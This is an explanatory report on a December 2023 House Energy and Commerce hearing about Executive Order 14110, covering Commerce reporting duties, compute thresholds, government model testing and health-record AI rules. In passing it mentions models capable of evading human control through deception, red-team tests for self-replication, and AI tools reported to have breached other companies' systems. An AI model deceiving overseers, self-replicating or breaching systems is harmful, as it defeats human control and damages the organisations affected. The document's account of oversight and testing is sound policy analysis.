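# The House Energy and Commerce hearing of December 13, 2023 on federal agencies and AI

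## The hearing and the executive order it examined

On December 13, 2023, the US House Committee on Energy and Commerce questioned officials from the departments of Commerce, Energy, and Health and Human Services about artificial intelligence. Six weeks earlier, President Joe Biden had signed Executive Order 14110, a long set of instructions to federal agencies on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI. Congress had passed no general law regulating AI, so the order was the closest thing the United States had to a national AI policy. The three departments were responsible for much of the work of carrying it out.

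Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Republican from Washington State, chaired the committee. Frank Pallone of New Jersey was its ranking member, the senior member of the minority party. The committee heard three witnesses. Saif Khan advised the Secretary of Commerce on critical and emerging technologies. Helena Fu directed an Energy Department office for the same technologies, which the department had launched the day before. Micky Tripathi was the national coordinator for health information technology at Health and Human Services, where his office certified electronic health record software.

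The hearing was titled "Leveraging Agency Expertise to Foster American AI Leadership and Innovation". Sean Kelly, a committee spokesman, told Axios beforehand that lawmakers wanted to understand how each agency could use its expertise, and to make sure the agencies were equipped for AI's effects on the wider economy. The larger question was how much of AI the government could govern through existing agencies and their existing powers, and where it would need a new law.

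### The committee's claim on AI

House rules assign fifteen subjects to the Energy and Commerce Committee, and AI is not one of them. The committee takes up AI through its jurisdiction over industries that use it. The committee's *Activity Report of the Committee on Energy and Commerce* (2025) lists the assigned subjects, which include interstate and foreign commerce, consumer protection, health, energy policy, the general management of the Energy Department, and the regulation of communications. The oversight plan that members adopted in January 2023 mentioned AI twice, once among the emerging technologies to watch at the Commerce Department and once as a beneficial use of personal data that privacy rules should not undercut.

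Other committees could also claim jurisdiction. House rules give the Science Committee jurisdiction over the government's nonmilitary energy laboratories and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department body that develops measurement methods and voluntary standards. The executive order gave both large roles.

In autumn 2023 the committee examined AI one sector at a time. Its subcommittee on innovation, data and commerce began on October 18 with data and privacy. The House had no Speaker at the time, and Pallone (2023), in *Pallone Stresses Need for Comprehensive, Federal Privacy Legislation*, doubted how much members could accomplish without one. A hearing on energy followed the next day, and one on communications networks on November 14. Akin's *House Energy and Commerce Committee Continues Exploration of AI Across Sectors* (2023), a law firm's summary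 of those three sessions, records calls for a federal privacy law at each one. The health subcommittee met on November 29, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Hearing on "Understanding How AI is Changing Health Care"* (2023).

The December 13 hearing was the last in the series and the first time the full committee had met on AI. The energy subcommittee had heard from a software executive and a utility researcher, and the health subcommittee from the chief medical officer of a hospital system. The full committee called only government officials, so members could ask them what they planned to do with the executive order.

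### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. A president can use one to direct a department to exercise a power that Congress has already granted, to write guidance, to study a problem or to finish a task by a certain date. Because an order is not a statute, it cannot create a new federal crime or appropriate money. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills by order, since such a power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution.

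This limit hardly affected most of Order 14110, because a president needs no special law to ask a department for a report, but it did matter for the parts that applied to private companies. To make developers of the most powerful AI models report to the Commerce Department, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. In the record of a U.S. House hearing from December 6, 2023, a subcommittee chair from another committee called these "extraordinary emergency powers".

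A president can also revoke an executive order at any time. President Donald Trump revoked Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. Revoking an order ends the president's instructions, but it does not by itself repeal a regulation that an agency has issued under its own statute. The activities the three witnesses described were therefore much more likely to survive a change of president if they rested on an older law than if they rested on the order alone.

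### What Order 14110 told agencies to do

The order describes AI as having "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril". It is long because it assigns so many tasks. Harris and Jaikaran (2023) counted more than 100 specific actions for more than 50 federal entities, across eight policy areas, in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, a Congressional Research Service guide.

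| Policy area | Main instructions to agencies |
|---|---|
| Safety and security | Develop repeatable ways to understand and reduce risks to biosecurity, cybersecurity, national security and critical infrastructure |
| Innovation and competition | Attract AI talent, examine new intellectual property questions, help startups and small businesses |
| Worker support | Study how AI may disrupt work and what could soften the disruption |
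| Bias and civil rights | Address the use of AI in criminal justice and in government benefits |
| Consumer protection | Enforce existing law against harms from AI, and identify powers that are missing |
| Privacy | Evaluate and reduce the risks of collecting, using and keeping personal data |
| Federal use of AI | Coordinate and guide agencies' own use of AI, and hire and train staff for it |
| International leadership | Work with allies on common principles and technical standards |

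The order's safety and security section alone had 27 requirements involving more than 30 federal entities. For example, NIST had 270 days, until July 26, 2024, to develop guidelines and best practices for safe and secure AI, with help from the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Science Foundation. To keep agencies on schedule, the order set up a White House AI Council under the president's deputy chief of staff for policy. All three departments at the hearing had seats on it.

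The consumer protection and privacy instructions show the limits of the president's authority. Agencies could enforce existing consumer protection laws and report which further powers they needed, but the order could not grant those powers. It could have agencies assess the privacy risks of data collection, but it gave the public no new right against companies that collect their data. The order encouraged independent regulators to act, as Harris and Jaikaran note, but gave them no deadlines. These regulators include the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission, which the Energy and Commerce Committee oversees.

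The government's own use of AI was easier to direct. Two days after the order, the White House budget office published draft rules that would require agencies to appoint chief AI officers, convene AI governance boards and publish inventories of their AI uses. The comment period ended on December 5, eight days before the hearing, and the office issued the final version in March 2024.

The order was 44 days old on the day of the hearing, and the officials had more plans than results to describe. *Statement of Saif Khan* (Khan, 2023) describes most of Commerce's work under the order as still to come. The department would issue guidelines, survey AI developers, and ask the public about models whose weights anyone can download. The main finished work in the statement predated the order. NIST had published a voluntary framework for managing AI risk in January 2023, and the department had tightened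 its export controls on advanced chips that October.

### The questions members brought

Committee rules require staff to send members a memo at least 48 hours before a hearing, except in unusual circumstances. In this one, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Energy and Commerce Full Committee Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the Republican majority's staff proposed six questions:

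1. Which AI technologies are people developing and using in different sectors of the economy?
2. What benefits and risks do they bring?
3. What do they mean for policy and data privacy, and how can lawmakers balance innovation and growth against consumer protection and other risks?
4. How do American investment in AI, use of it and governance of it compare with those of other countries?
5. How are agencies preparing to research, deploy and regulate AI?
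6. How do agencies work with industry and outside groups when they develop or regulate it?

Only the last two were about how agencies do their work. The first two returned to topics the subcommittees had covered all autumn. Most of the memo is similar background on power grids, robocalls, drug development and Medicare fraud. Its most alarming passage describes an MIT exercise in which students with no science training used chatbots and, within an hour, had a list of four viruses that could cause a pandemic. The staff gave the executive order one paragraph and a list of its eight policy areas. They did not mention that it requires AI developers to report to the Commerce Department.

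Rodgers had already criticized the order at the November 14 hearing. According to FedScoop's *House Energy & Commerce chair critiques Biden's AI executive order*, she objected to its "unnecessary and duplicative regulatory burdens" and asked for a lighter, market-driven approach. Doris Matsui of California, the senior Democrat on the communications subcommittee, praised the order's transparency requirements there. On December 13, according to the Washington Examiner's *Daily on Energy*, Rodgers worried that parts of the order had started down the path of the European Union, which had "over-regulated technological innovation out of existence". European negotiators had agreed on their AI Act only the week before, and no company yet had to obey it, so as a criticism of European AI rules, her remark was a prediction. The order was also much less restrictive than the Act, since most of it bound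 only the government.

Pallone welcomed the order and described what it required of each department. Health and Human Services had to set up a safety program to receive reports of harm from AI in health care and act on them. Energy had to address threats to critical infrastructure, along with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. Commerce had to write guidance on watermarks and other ways of identifying AI-generated content. But in *Pallone Opening Remarks at Hearing with Biden Administration Officials on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he did not think this was enough, because Americans' data still lacked sufficient protection. He and Rodgers both wanted Congress to pass a national privacy law as the groundwork for any regulation of AI. Akin's *House Energy and Commerce Committee Holds First AI Hearing* (2023) lists six more members, from both parties, who called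 for a federal standard that day.

The questioning moved among many subjects. Members of both parties asked Fu about the electric grid. *HHS*, an account in the trade magazine Medical Economics, lists other topics, including the energy efficiency of supercomputers and children hooked on phone apps. Michael Burgess, a Texas Republican and a physician, used some of his time to complain about what Medicare pays doctors, and asked Tripathi to take the message back to the health secretary. Such shifts in topic are common in a large committee where each member gets five minutes and the turns alternate between the parties. Few subjects get a second round, and a witness who gives a general answer often faces no follow-up.

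### The record

Under the committee's rules, members have ten business days after a hearing to submit further written questions, and the chair must put the witnesses' replies in the hearing record. The rules also make written opening statements part of the permanent record and require witnesses to file their testimony in advance. The Benton Institute's *Leveraging Agency Expertise To Foster American AI Leadership And Innovation* (2023) lists written testimony from all three officials.

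The exchanges between members and witnesses are harder to establish. The House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' page, *Hearing on "Leveraging Agency Expertise to Foster American AI Leadership and Innovation"* (2023), has Pallone's statement and a livestream, but no transcript or written answers. Accounts of the questioning therefore rely on the video and on incomplete press reports. The Washington Examiner's reporters covered energy and published before the hearing ended. Medical Economics wrote for doctors and focused on Tripathi. Neither quotes any answer from Khan, whose department had the most contested job under the order.

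Outside groups also sent the committee their views. TechNet (2023), a lobby group for technology companies, wrote to Rodgers and Pallone the day before the hearing. It asked for a federal privacy law that would override state laws, and for money and oversight for NIST, whose AI workload it called "exponentially increasing". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, asked the committee in *U S Chamber of Commerce Testimony AI Commission Report* (2023) to enter in the record a report by the Chamber's AI commission, which had heard 87 witnesses and recommended using existing law first and then filling the gaps. The minority's page lists neither letter, and it is unclear whether the committee entered either in the record.

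## Commerce: reports from AI developers, model testing and the dispute over legal authority

Section 4.2 of the order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until January 28, 2024, to require companies developing the largest AI models to report to the government. Khan's written statement covered this in one sentence, which said that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce body that runs export controls and surveys of industry, would issue "ongoing surveys" asking developers how they build advanced models and keep them safe. The statement did not mention that companies would have to answer, or that the authority for this was the Defense Production Act.

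### What companies had to report

The duty applied to any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to develop one. The order defined this as a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), useful in many contexts, and capable of tasks that pose a serious risk to security, public health or safety. These tasks included helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to prevent users from using these abilities.

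The text in the Federal Register (2023) lists what a company had to report:

1. Its current and planned training of such models, and how it protected the training from sophisticated attackers.
2. Who owned and held the model's weights, the trained parameters that anyone needs in order to run it, and how the company guarded them.
3. The results of red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model fail or cause harm, and what the company had done to meet its safety objectives.

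The order directed NIST to write guidance for red-team tests. Until NIST issued it, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, and self-replication, but they did not have to run any.

Separately, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power, whether or not they trained models on it.

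### Which models and clusters counted

The order used computing power as a stand-in for danger, which is hard to judge before a model is trained. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations such as additions or multiplications). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. A computing cluster was covered if its machines were in one data center, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second.

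A common rule of thumb estimates the operations needed to train a language model as 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For a hypothetical model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, this gives:

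6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

Its developer would have to report. Training it on 16 trillion tokens instead would take 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the threshold, although the two models might have very similar abilities.

A cluster exactly at the reporting threshold would take about 14 days to train the larger model, reaching 10²⁶ operations after 11.6 days. Those are minimum times, because real training uses only part of a cluster's theoretical speed. At 40 percent of that speed, training the model would take about 35 days. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip at the time of the hearing, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second in a number format common in training, so a cluster at the threshold would contain about 100,000 of them. A developer with half that many would have no cluster to report, but could still train a reportable model in about ten weeks.

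In a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), BIS put the number of companies above these thresholds at between zero and 15, and noted that all or virtually all models then in use had needed fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

### Khan's other instruments

Khan's statement covered several other ways Commerce could influence AI. Some were or would become binding law, while others depended on voluntary cooperation from companies.

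| Instrument | Legal basis | Does it bind companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from AI developers | Defense Production Act | Yes |
| Export controls on AI chips | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Yes |
| Checks on foreign cloud customers | International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Only once Commerce issues a final rule |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | NIST's role in writing voluntary guidance | No |
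| Testing by the AI Safety Institute | Agreements with developers | No company has to sign one |
| Study of openly available model weights | The order's request for a report | No |

The chip controls have lasted best. Khan said the October 2023 update was meant to limit access to the computing power needed for next-generation models and military AI. The controls rest on their own statute, and Commerce is still tightening them. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) reported a new interim final rule, which agencies issue without first asking for comments.

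The cloud rule would have made American providers report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines and collect the same reports from foreign resellers of their services. In a message to Congress (*House Document 118-75*), Biden based the rule on a continuing national emergency over malicious cyber activity, so the dispute about the Defense Production Act did not affect it. Under the interim definition, a training run counted only if it exceeded 10²⁶ operations and took place on a cluster above the reporting threshold. A foreign customer could therefore have trained the hypothetical model on a cluster half that size without triggering a report. Commerce proposed the rule in January 2024 but had not finalized it when Biden left office.

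Companies face no penalty for ignoring NIST's framework, but the order included a way to make parts of it mandatory. It directed the Department of Homeland Security to work the framework into its safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, and then directed agencies to take steps toward mandating those guidelines, in whole or in part.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on communications policy, was responsible for the study of model weights. Its head, Alan Davidson, opened the public consultation on the day of the hearing, according to Communications Daily's *Davidson Wants NTIA to Focus on Pragmatic, Law-Based AI Solutions*. A developer cannot take back a model after releasing its weights, so some people wanted the government to restrict the release of the most capable models. In its July 2024 report, NTIA recommended against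 restrictions for the time being but advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act if they grew.

### Whether the Defense Production Act allowed the reports

At the hearing, Axios reported, Rodgers called Biden's use of the Defense Production Act inconsistent because he had invoked it to require reports from AI developers but not to speed up environmental permits for chip plants. This is a reasonable complaint about priorities, but a weak legal argument. The power Biden used covers reports, records, inspections and sworn testimony, none of which would shorten an environmental review. An October 2024 law later exempted some federally funded chip plants from environmental review.

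Rodgers also thought the order covered too many kinds of risk, and said it "moves us into a permission based approval process". Khan replied that the department saw it as "really just an information gathering exercise". The text supports Khan, because Section 4.2 does not make a company wait for an answer before it trains or releases a model, and it gives Commerce no power to refuse.

It is less clear that the Act let the president demand this information at all. Section 705 allows the president to obtain information from "any person" when it is "necessary or appropriate" to administer or enforce the Act. Congress specified that this power covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense, which it defined to include military and energy production, homeland security and space. Presidents had delegated the power to Commerce, and BIS was already using it to survey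 industries.

Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican who chaired an Oversight subcommittee, held a hearing on the question in March 2024. She called this use of the Act "quite frankly, illegal" (House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, *White House Overreach on AI*, 2024). She cited a letter from 20 state attorneys general, who argued that the Act lets the government promote production but not regulate a new technology.

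Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, gave the most detailed legal argument. He said that the Act exists to protect the supply of goods for national defense, and that supply was not under threat because the United States already led the world in AI. Even if it were, he argued, reports about risks would not increase production. He added that the president could not use the Act to get ahead of Congress, which was then considering 28 bills on AI.

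The text of section 705 does not require a shortage, so an official can study an industry's capacity and find it adequate. But the information must serve the purposes of the Act, and Chilson had a better point on this requirement. He told Mace that the order offered "no limiting principle". AI is useful for defense, but so are most advanced technologies, and the same reasoning could support compulsory reports from almost any of them.

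Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, raised the same challenge with Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo that June. He argued that the Act was for munitions supply in wartime, that the country was not at war, and that AI developers were not part of the defense supply chain. Raimondo acknowledged that "it's not tanks and missiles" but answered that defense now depends on AI, semiconductors, satellites and drones. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which opposed the reporting duty, published the exchange in *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024). Obernolte's point about wartime is weak, since the Act's definition of national defense does not require a war. But Raimondo's answer, as the foundation quotes it, did not explain why defense required these particular reports.

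BIS gave that explanation in its September 2024 proposed rule. It argued that makers of military equipment, surveillance devices and cybersecurity software already used AI and would need the most capable models to stay competitive. BIS said the government therefore had to know who was building such models, and whether they were reliable and secure enough for defense work. This reasoning fits an industrial study fairly well, but the argument for collecting red-team results on biological weapons is more strained. BIS wanted to know what adversaries might do with a model, so that it could judge whether the defense industry needed investment to counter them. A government can legitimately want to know this, but it concerns the dangers of AI more than its supply. No court ruled on the question before Trump revoked the order.

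### The comparison with Europe and the Democratic case

Rodgers's warning that the order followed the European Union had some basis, because the order and the EU's AI Act both used training compute to identify the most powerful models. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the order's threshold.

The AI Act requires developers of those models to assess and reduce risks and to report serious incidents, and regulators can fine them if they do not. It also bans some uses of AI and makes providers of high-risk systems show that the systems meet its requirements before selling them. Section 4.2 required only reports, so a developer could have described a worrying test result and released the model anyway without breaking any rule in the order.

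Some critics described the duty as heavier than it was. The order asked for the results of tests that companies ran themselves, but Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, told Mace's subcommittee that developers would have to submit to "government-run red teaming". Mace said firms would have to share their secrets daily, but BIS later proposed quarterly reports. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors free markets, noted that 18 of the world's 25 largest digital technology companies were American, and credited light regulation. Even if light regulation was the cause, his figure is weak evidence of whether reports from at most 15 large companies would slow them down.

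Mace's concern about security was more practical. Commerce would be collecting details of the most valuable AI systems in the country, and hackers had broken into Raimondo's email account the year before. The Defense Production Act restricts the government's publication of such information, but that would not prevent hackers from stealing it. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to store it.

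Democrats defended the order as a way to manage risk without giving up American leadership. FedScoop reported that Matsui had made that case at the November hearing. At the March hearing, Gerald Connolly of Virginia, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said that the United States had often written rules that helped new industries grow by earning consumers' trust. He also quoted witnesses Republicans had invited to an earlier hearing, who had called the order an important first step.

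Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, the Democrats' witness, said that Biden had turned to the Defense Production Act because Congress had not acted. That explains his choice, but inaction by Congress does not give a president new powers. Her explanation also suggests that Congress should legislate, which some Republicans wanted too. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota had told reporters a week before the hearing that he did not doubt Biden's intentions, but would "like to do this with legislation".

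### What became of the reporting duty

BIS sent a mandatory survey to AI developers on January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline. Its September proposal would have required companies to report each quarter any training run above 10²⁶ operations, or any large cluster, that they planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. After its last such activity, the company would have to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report.

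The proposal also changed the definition of a large cluster by raising the minimum network speed to 300 gigabits per second and dropping the condition that all the machines be in one data center. BIS left biological models to a separate survey. BIS estimated the total work at 5,000 hours a year, which would be about 330 hours each for 15 companies.

The comment period closed on October 11, 2024, less than four weeks before the presidential election. BIS had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and it appears not to have issued one since. The January 2024 survey may be the only report developers had to file under section 4.2.

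The new administration was still willing to compel AI developers, and one of its orders went far beyond requiring a quarterly report. In June 2026, Commerce ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to cut off foreign access to its two most advanced models on national security grounds, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

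Khan hoped that the AI Safety Institute would remain "the hub" of the government's work on AI safety after finishing its tasks under the order. The institute would write guidance on red-teaming, work with the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation to provide places to test models, and run a consortium of companies, academics and civil society groups. It could not demand access to models, so it relied on agreements with developers, and it reached the first of these with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024.

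The institute could continue under a new president because it did not depend on the order's compulsory powers. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* records that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026 the center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had renegotiated its two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reported. The new agreements allow the government to evaluate models before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

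On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on advanced models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's. Developers can share their most powerful models with the government for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that the order prohibits licensing or preclearance. Khan had likewise denied in 2023 that the government wanted to approve models. Biden's order required companies to send reports, while Trump's lets officials examine the models themselves, but only if companies agree.

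The administration finalized voluntary tests of AI models' hacking ability in August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. A White House official gave no immediate details of how the government would measure or report the results, according to Rozen (2026), *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later declined to produce key documents about the framework, despite an agreement that followed a public-records lawsuit.

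The center has become less open and less stable. In April 2026, the administration pushed out its director, Collin Burns, after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months. In June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told the center to stop publishing its test findings (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). By November, the center had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

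It also had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. Some critics fear this will let politics influence the center's findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money and attention. Some of the center's work still reaches the public through partners. Also in October, Scale AI published a test of the risks AI models pose in chemistry, the first benchmark from a partnership with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

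Obernolte, who had challenged Raimondo over the reporting duty, supports the center. In a January 2026 statement to a subcommittee of the House Science Committee, he praised the center's assessment of the Chinese developer DeepSeek and announced a bill that would establish the center by statute. Without such a law, an administration can cut the center's staff, rename it or stop it from publishing at any time.

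## Energy and Health: laboratories, the power grid and rules for medical software

The Energy Department, like the AI Safety Institute, had no general power over AI developers. Its influence came from its supercomputers, laboratories and thousands of scientists with security clearances. Health and Human Services had much stronger legal powers, but only over particular products and payments, such as medical devices and Medicare.

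### What Energy owned

Fu (2023), in *Testimony of Helena Fu*, argued largely by listing the Department of Energy's resources. The department operated four of the ten fastest supercomputers in the world, counting only machines with public benchmark results. One of them, Frontier in Tennessee, ranked first and was the first in the country to perform 10¹⁸ operations per second. The department also ran 34 research facilities that outside scientists could use, and its 17 national laboratories had more than 70,000 workers.

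The Energy Department built its supercomputers for scientific simulation, which needs high numerical precision, so their ranking says little about their value for training AI. At the lower precision common in AI training, Frontier's 37,632 graphics processors could in theory perform about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, about a seventh of the speed at which the order required companies to report a cluster. At 40 percent of its theoretical speed, Frontier would have needed about 200 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, and could have done no other research during that time. The department was well equipped to study and test advanced models, but not to compete with companies in training the largest ones.

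Fu also wrote that department-supported research produced a new AI method or evaluation technique "every single day" on average, but she did not explain the count. Her individual examples are more informative. Laboratories of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, had used AI to shorten some analyses of weapons materials from weeks to seconds. Others had trained a model on virus genomes instead of human language to study how the virus behind COVID-19 evolved.

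The executive order gave the department a mixture of research and safety work:

- Build testbeds, which are controlled settings for trying out AI systems.
- Help conduct red-team tests, and evaluate whether people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- Assess the risks AI could pose to critical infrastructure.
- Start a pilot program to train 500 new scientists.
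- Study how AI could improve planning, permitting, investment and operations for the electric grid.
- Work with partners to build large AI models for science, energy and national security.
- Help Commerce decide which models and computing clusters companies had to report.

Fu's new Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies was to coordinate this work. Dabbs reported in *DOE launches AI office* (2023) that Fu had also become the department's chief AI officer, and that her office would cover biotechnology, quantum computing and semiconductors as well as AI.

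### Risks that companies cannot assess alone

Fu gave three reasons why industry could not manage the risks of AI alone. Intelligence and national security agencies held much of the information about threats. Companies invested according to what their customers wanted, which might not protect everyone else. And American companies were competing with well-funded foreign governments.

Her point about secret information is strongest for nuclear weapons. A tester has to know which bomb designs work to judge whether a chatbot has revealed something useful about them, and US law classifies that knowledge. A company without cleared staff cannot write the right test questions or grade the answers. Fu said NNSA was already working with industry to analyze what AI models produced. In biology and cybersecurity, universities and private companies have much of the expertise, so a developer can hire people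 to do more of the testing. Foreign competition is a reason to fund research, but it does not determine who should test models.

The Energy Department continued its testing after the hearing. In November 2024, the AI Safety Institute formed a task force on national security risks that included the department and ten of its laboratories. NNSA also tested Anthropic's Claude models for nuclear risks. In August 2025, NNSA and Anthropic announced that they had built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations, to detect dangerous questions about nuclear technology. It was right 96 percent of the time in early tests. The project is a good example of what Fu had in mind, since Anthropic could not have checked the classifier's nuclear judgments without the government's help, but it also depended entirely on Anthropic's willingness to take part.

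### The grid and data centers

The Washington Examiner reported that when members asked about the electric grid, Fu described three areas of work: helping operators manage a more complex grid, protecting it from attack, and dealing with the "instability" that AI could cause. Data centers can use so much electricity that they strain the local supply. Fu said her department was working on all of this with utilities "big and small".

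Fu's written statement has more on defending the grid than on supplying data centers. Laboratories were developing software to detect cyberattacks on local power networks and studying how one failure sets off others. On electricity demand, Fu mainly pointed to more efficient computing. The laboratories had cut the energy used per operation 200-fold over two decades.

Efficiency reduces total electricity demand only if computing grows more slowly than efficiency improves, and AI computing was growing very fast. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a Department of Energy laboratory, estimated in December 2024 that data centers used 4.4 percent of US electricity in 2023 and would use 6.7 to 12 percent by 2028. The department could fund research and advise utilities, but it did not usually decide which power plants or transmission lines to build.

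The same committee took up the problem again in April 2025. Turk (2025), who had been deputy energy secretary under Biden, testified that solar, wind and storage were the quickest way to power new data centers. Natural gas was plentiful, but there were not enough turbines to burn it.

Fu also told members that AI could help speed up the permitting of energy projects. Her written statement suggested that it could shorten planning and permitting for critical infrastructure "from years to weeks". This seems optimistic, because AI can search old environmental reviews and draft new ones, but it cannot shorten a legally required comment period or settle a lawsuit. The department published its study of AI and the grid in April 2024.

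### From Fu's office to the Genesis Mission

After Trump revoked the order, the Energy Department still had its laboratories and the money Congress had given them. In November 2025, he signed an order that put the laboratories at the center of his program, the Genesis Mission. It aims to connect their supercomputers, AI systems, quantum computers and scientific instruments on one platform, and to double the productivity of American research and development.

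At a House Science Committee hearing that December, Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, said that he directed the mission and was personally accountable for it, according to Nimitz Tech (2025), a newsletter that summarizes congressional hearings. The department had announced $320 million for shared computing, scientific data and new AI models. It had also reorganized and created new offices, including one for AI and quantum technology, two of the four fields Fu's office had covered.

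The Genesis Mission kept much of what Fu had proposed, including scientific AI models, shared data and partnerships with industry, but gave less attention to the dangers of AI. When a member asked how Congress should measure success, Gil named growth in computing capacity, in data ready for AI, and in the use of AI models to solve scientific problems. The department could meet these goals without testing any commercial models for dangerous abilities. Gil did promise tight security, experiments to check the models' predictions, and a process for deciding which research to keep secret.

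Democrats asked how the mission's promise of a better grid fit with the department's cancellation of grid projects, including one in Oregon. Gil said he had not been involved in those decisions.

### Health's existing powers and new plans

In *Statement of Micky Tripathi*, Tripathi (2023) could point to several binding rules. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), part of Health and Human Services, had authorized more than 690 medical devices that used AI. Some help doctors find polyps during a colonoscopy, and others detect eye disease in people with diabetes. A company generally needs the FDA's permission to sell such a device, so medical devices that used AI already faced the kind of approval process that Rodgers did not want for AI in general. For nearly all of these devices, the maker only had to show that its product was about as safe and effective as one already on the market.

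Tripathi told members that he and his colleagues were "AI optimists", but that their approach was "don't trust without verifying". As Medical Economics reported, the department had five priorities:

1. Write policies and guidance for using AI safely.
2. Improve the quality and safety of AI through testing and standards.
3. Use grants and contracts to encourage responsible AI.
4. Educate the public, health workers and state governments.
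5. Use more AI within the department.

Tripathi's written statement added that the department was looking for areas where it might need more authority from Congress.

Tripathi hoped AI would reduce burnout among doctors and nurses, which prompted Representative Burgess to complain about Medicare pay. Burgess argued that the government had relied on doctors and nurses during the pandemic and then let their pay fall behind inflation, signaling that it did not value their work. He said it was "kind of common sense" that keeping them in their jobs would take better pay. He had a point that saving a doctor an hour of paperwork with software does not make up for falling pay, but Tripathi's office had no control over Medicare's fees.

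The department published a strategic plan for AI in January 2025, days before Trump took office. Biden's order had directed the department to run the safety program that Pallone described by working with patient safety organizations. Hospitals join these organizations voluntarily, so the program could not have required them to report. Trump removed the instruction to run the program when he revoked the order. In December 2025, the department released a new strategy that concentrated on its own use of AI, the last of Tripathi's five priorities.

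### How the HTI-1 rule worked

Tripathi also had news for the committee. In his spoken statement, he announced that the department had released a final rule that morning on AI in electronic health records. His written statement still described it as a proposal from April 2023. The rule, known as HTI-1, came from the office he led, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). It worked in four steps:

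1. A developer asks for federal certification of its health record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to avoid cuts to their Medicare payments. According to Tripathi, 97 percent of hospitals and almost 80 percent of doctors' practices used it.
2. If the developer supplies a predictive tool with the software, such as a warning that a patient may be developing sepsis, it must give users 31 pieces of information about the tool. These include who built and paid for it, which patients it is for, what data it learned from, how well it performs and what its known risks are.
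3. The developer must also identify and manage the tool's risks.
4. The hospital decides whether to use the tool. The rule sets no minimum accuracy.

Tripathi compared the information to a "nutrition label", and others call it a model card. A study he cited shows why a hospital might want one. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used sepsis model on patients at a Michigan hospital system and found that it missed two-thirds of those who developed sepsis and performed much worse than its developer had reported. A model card would have helped a hospital find out how the developer had tested the model, and on whom.

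Developers had to supply the label information only for tools they provided themselves. If a hospital added another company's tool, the record software's developer had to include a place for the same information but did not have to fill it in.

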